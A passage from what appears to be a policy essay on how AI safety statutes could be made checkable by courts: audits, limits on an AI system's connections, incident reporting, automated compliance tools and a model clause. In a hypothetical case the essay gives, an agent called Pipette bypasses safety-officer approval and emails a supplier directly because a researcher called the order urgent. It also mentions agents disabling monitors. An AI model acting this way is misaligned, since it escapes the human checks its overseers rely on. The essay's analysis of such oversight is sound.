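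The researchers tested the four changes only as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. For example, repeat visits achieve little if auditors can still win business with a reputation for leniency.

The new American laws keep much of Gujarat's old system. The table compares the trial with the text that the Illinois General Assembly published in May and the final text of California's SB 813, which GovBuddy reproduces.

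| | Gujarat trial | Illinois | California, SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The developer | The audited company may pay, at market rates |
| Can pay depend on the result? | Only on its accuracy | No | No |
| Does anybody repeat the work? | Yes, a random fifth | Not required | Not required |

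Illinois also bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and California must develop procedures for suspending verification organisations that lack independence. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but auditors still want the developer to hire them again next year.

An AI audit is harder to repeat than a chemical measurement. A second auditor can rerun a test or search the same records, but no instrument can check the first auditor's opinion that a developer "substantially complied". A regulator could partly solve this by planting known faults, such as a missing approval in a set of records, and paying auditors according to how many they find. It would also need penalties that developers fear. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, which is probably why they cut their pollution the most.

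### Limits on connections and permissions

A statute can avoid some difficult questions about a model's inclinations by regulating what the model can reach. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates claims that a system is safe from claims that it is safe only under stated constraints. Constraints are usually much easier to check. A law might forbid connecting a model to power-grid controls, DNA-synthesis machines or the computers that store its weights unless a regulator has approved the connection. An inspector could verify compliance from network settings, accounts and logs.

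The law could also restrict what a system may do without a person's approval. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes software that sorts an AI system's actions by how serious and reversible they are. People approve irreversible actions in advance and review moderately risky ones afterwards, while the rest receive only spot checks.

A limit on connections, like a proved network barrier, works whatever the model's objectives are, but it prevents only harms that need the blocked connection. It won't stop a model from explaining a dangerous procedure to someone who has a laboratory. It also won't work if the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then connect the model to anything.

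Approval takes time as well. One chatbot in Paul and Nandy's study gave 12,000 answers a day, and staff reviewed 50 of them. At 30 seconds each, approving every answer would take 100 hours of work a day, and tired reviewers would soon approve everything. An approval requirement therefore suits rare and serious actions.

### Duties after an incident, and standards that change

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A court can easily check whether a developer met these deadlines, but the law's definition of a critical safety incident leaves out most near misses, and the reporting section doesn't require the developer to fix anything.

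A stronger statute would specify events that appear in a log, such as an agent contacting a computer outside its permitted list or disabling a monitor. After such an event, the developer would have to report it, suspend the affected use and correct its safety case, whether or not anybody was hurt. This law would probably have covered many of OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control. Developers might respond by logging less, so the law would also have to require logging. It could treat prompt and honest reports leniently, as aviation regulators do.

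Some changes to a system should also trigger a new assessment. In Paul and Nandy's study, staff rebuilt a chatbot's library of reference documents every week. Over six weeks, the chatbot's rate of invented facts on a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2 to 7.1 per cent. Nobody reassessed the system, because its weights hadn't changed.

The legal standard will go out of date too. Illinois's emergency management agency can only recommend changes to the law, in yearly reports starting in 2029. California's SB 813 requires the state to revise its criteria for verification organisations regularly, but those criteria apply to the organisations, not the models they check. A stronger statute would let an agency update the required tests and the list of restricted connections, and make each version expire after 18 months unless the agency renewed it. Frequent changes make the law harder to follow,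 and a court would have to establish which version applied on the day of release.

### Automated compliance

AI systems may soon do much of the checking themselves. In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) argue that human experts can't keep up with AI systems that change constantly. They propose an "Inspector" program that decides whether a system complies with the law, and a "Mechanic" program that alters the system's code, data or model if it doesn't. The cycle repeats until the Inspector finds no violation.

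The Inspector needs complete, current and trustworthy information. Marino and Lane warn that the Inspector may pass a system that breaks the law if any information is missing, and they describe verifying outsiders' data remotely as an open problem. The repair loop is also a risk, because a Mechanic that keeps trying may find a change that passes inspection without fixing the fault, much as a developer that submits 20 versions of a model may get one through by luck.

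*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could do part of the Inspector's job. A model wrote 120 extracts from technical documents about invented systems, such as tools for hiring and credit scoring. Three people with legal training scored each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article of the EU AI Act. Ten language models then did the same. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed most closely with the experts, coming within one point of their median score on all but 7 extracts, while o3 mini scored 54 per cent of them too high. These models date from 2025, so current ones may well do better.

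The experts agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. On one credit-scoring extract, two experts gave the highest score for compliance and the third gave the lowest. This matters for court-verifiability because they had all read the same evidence about the same legal duty. A single program could be more consistent, but that would not show that it had read the law correctly.

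The benchmark can't show whether automated checks predict safe behaviour, because the systems in it don't exist. A court that uses a language model to read compliance documents learns faster what the developer wrote. Marino, Hunter and colleagues also warn that developers could tailor their documents to get a favourable assessment from the model.

Automated checks provide more evidence about a system's behaviour when they run the system. Paul and Nandy's software applies 43 pass-or-fail criteria, some of which concern documents and others attacks on the system. When the software was used on a chatbot, 8 per cent of a set of 200 attacks obtained prohibited advice. The software reproduced all eight findings of a manual audit in 18 hours of labour instead of 72. But the study covered only two systems, and the attacks have the same limits as other tests.

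The software also defines vague legal words explicitly. For "appropriate" robustness, it requires the higher of a published minimum and the provider's claimed performance minus a permitted drop. A court can see this threshold and hear arguments about it. But a provider that claims poor performance has to meet only the minimum, so somebody still has to set that minimum well. Paul and Nandy warn that a pass certifies only that a system meets the criteria in the software.

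O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, propose an "automatability trigger", which would delay a law until adequate tools exist to automate compliance with it. Their example is a law penalising the unauthorised export of models that greatly help an untrained person engineer a pathogen. It would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that a tool could identify such models at a cost of at most $10,000 each, with false-positive and false-negative rates of no more than 1 per cent. They also suggest that a firm that properly used an approved tool could receive a rebuttable presumption of compliance, or even protection from negligence suits.

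The trigger would keep costs down, but a tool's error rate would be very hard to establish. By the rule of three, showing that a tool misses at most 1 per cent of dangerous models requires testing it on about 300 dangerous models without a miss. Nobody has 300 models known to be this dangerous, so testers would have to build imitations, which might be easier to detect than real ones. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the dangerous capabilities might arrive before the tools, in which case the law would take effect too late.

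### A model clause

A clause that combines several of these proposals might read as follows:

1. A developer may not release a covered system until the Agency accepts its safety case. The developer bears the burden of supporting every step.
2. The safety case must show that the system's annual probability of causing a mass-casualty event is below the limit in the Agency's regulations.
3. The system may not take an action on the Agency's restricted list unless a named person approves it.
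4. The Agency assigns an auditor at random and pays the auditor from a levy on developers. A second auditor repeats a random fifth of the work.
5. If an event contradicts a step in the safety case, the developer must report it within 72 hours and suspend the affected use until the Agency accepts a corrected version.
6. A court reviewing the Agency's decision asks whether the record supports each step and the conclusion as a whole. It does not decide afresh whether the system is safe.
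7. The Agency's acceptance is not a defence to a claim for harm.

Kierans and colleagues would instead cap the liability of certified developers, as American law does for nuclear operators. The cap would encourage developers to seek certification, but the victims of a mistaken approval might go uncompensated.

Suppose a company wants to sell Pipette, an AI agent that plans experiments for biology laboratories and orders their supplies, including made-to-order DNA. The Agency's limit is ten in a million per year. Pipette could contribute to a catastrophe by ordering dangerous DNA or by advising someone who wants to make a weapon. The company's safety case has seven steps, whose figures are invented for this example.

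| Step | Evidence | Expert judgement or untested assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Pipette can't order DNA without a safety officer's approval | Machine-checked proof about the ordering program | Assumption: no other way to order exists |
| 2. At most one dangerous order a year reaches an officer | Past orders | Judgement: Pipette will not change what people order |
| 3. Officers miss at most 1% of dangerous orders | 300 planted orders, none missed | Assumption: real orders resemble planted ones |
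| 4. The DNA supplier misses at most 1% of those that remain | A separate test with 300 planted orders, none missed | Assumption: the supplier and the officers make independent mistakes |
| 5. At most one in 20 dangerous deliveries causes mass casualties | A panel of biologists | Judgement |
| 6. Pipette gives a harmful answer to at most one hostile request in a million | Three million hostile test requests, no harmful answers | Assumption: real attackers are no better than the testers |
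| 7. Pipette gets 100 hostile requests a year, and one harmful answer in 100 causes mass casualties | Usage records and a panel of security experts | Judgement |

Steps 2 to 5 put the yearly risk from DNA orders at 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05, or five in a million. Steps 6 and 7 add one in a million from advice. The total is six in a million, so Pipette passes on paper. A court could rerun the proof, confirm that the tests took place and check the arithmetic.

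Then the auditor finds that the safety officers and the supplier use the same list of dangerous DNA sequences, so a sequence missing from the list would get past both. In the worst case, the second check adds nothing and the risk from orders is one in 2,000, which is 50 times the limit. The Agency refuses the application, and the company sues.

The refusal stands because the company has the burden of showing that the two checks fail independently, and the record contains no evidence that they do. The court doesn't have to decide whether Pipette is dangerous, and another judge with the same record would very likely reach the same result. The company can repair the step by finding a supplier with a different screening method and sending planted orders through both checks together. To show that the checks jointly miss at most one order in 10,000, it would need to send about 30,000 planted orders,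 with none getting past both checks.

More testing can't fix step 6 in the same way. If someone found a wording that worked one time in ten and all 100 hostile requests used it, Pipette would give ten harmful answers a year, and the annual risk of catastrophe would be about 10 per cent. The company could sell Pipette only to vetted laboratories and block questions about listed pathogens. The safety case would then depend on the vetting and blocking, and the court would have to rely heavily on the Agency's experts.

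Suppose the Agency accepts this version. Six months later, a researcher tells Pipette that an order is urgent, and Pipette emails a second supplier directly. The DNA is harmless and nobody is hurt, so the company would probably have nothing to report under California's SB 53. Under the model clause, the email contradicts step 1, so the company must report it within 72 hours and suspend ordering. A judge can check from the email and system logs whether the company did so.

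### Objections

Safety rules can become very expensive. O'Keefe and Frazier cite an estimate that quality requirements account for 23 per cent of the cost of concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of steel in nuclear plants. Marino, Hunter and colleagues cite an estimate of only €7,500 for assessing one system under the EU AI Act, but a full safety case with 30,000 planted orders would cost far more. Requiring one makes sense only for systems that could plausibly cause a catastrophe, so whether the law was worth its cost would depend largely on how it defined "covered system".

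High fixed costs also favour large firms. O'Keefe and Frazier cite a working paper that found the EU's privacy law drove about a third of available apps from Google's app store. Legislators often respond by exempting small companies, but an exemption would defeat the purpose of the statute if a company with 30 employees could build a dangerous agent. It would be better to let small firms reuse the accepted safety case of a model they license, so they have to argue only for the safety of what they add. Public money could pay for some of their tests.

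Putting the burden of proof on developers will block some safe systems. Suppose developers submit 100 systems for approval in a year and two are dangerous. The Agency rejects those two, along with 30 safe ones whose developers can't support their arguments. If each of the 30 would have produced $1 billion of benefits, the rule costs $30 billion. It is worth having if the two dangerous systems would have done more than $30 billion of harm in total. That much harm is plausible for systems that could cause mass casualties but not for most hiring tools, so a statute should shift the burden to developers only for catastrophic risks.

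False confidence is harder to prevent. Safety engineers call safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety". Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, which found that formal compliance hid "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Pipette's figure of six in a million looks precise, but several of its inputs are guesses. The Agency should publish the judgements and assumptions next to the number, and someone should be assigned to attack the argument. An influential proposal would have regulators read a "risk case" alongside each safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, reviewed and rejected risk cases. An independent auditor can do some of what a risk case is meant to do, as Pipette's auditor did by finding the shared list.

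Auditors of this quality are scarce. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the state's law "describes a profession that does not exist". Random assignment makes the shortage worse, because it needs several qualified auditors without ties to any developer. A regulator could begin with work that requires less new expertise. Ordinary security auditors can check connections, permissions and logs, and universities can repeat tests, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. Far fewer people can judge whether a model's test results support a claim about its future behaviour. The regulator would have to compete with AI companies to hire them, and until it succeeded, developers would wait a long time for reviews or get weak ones.
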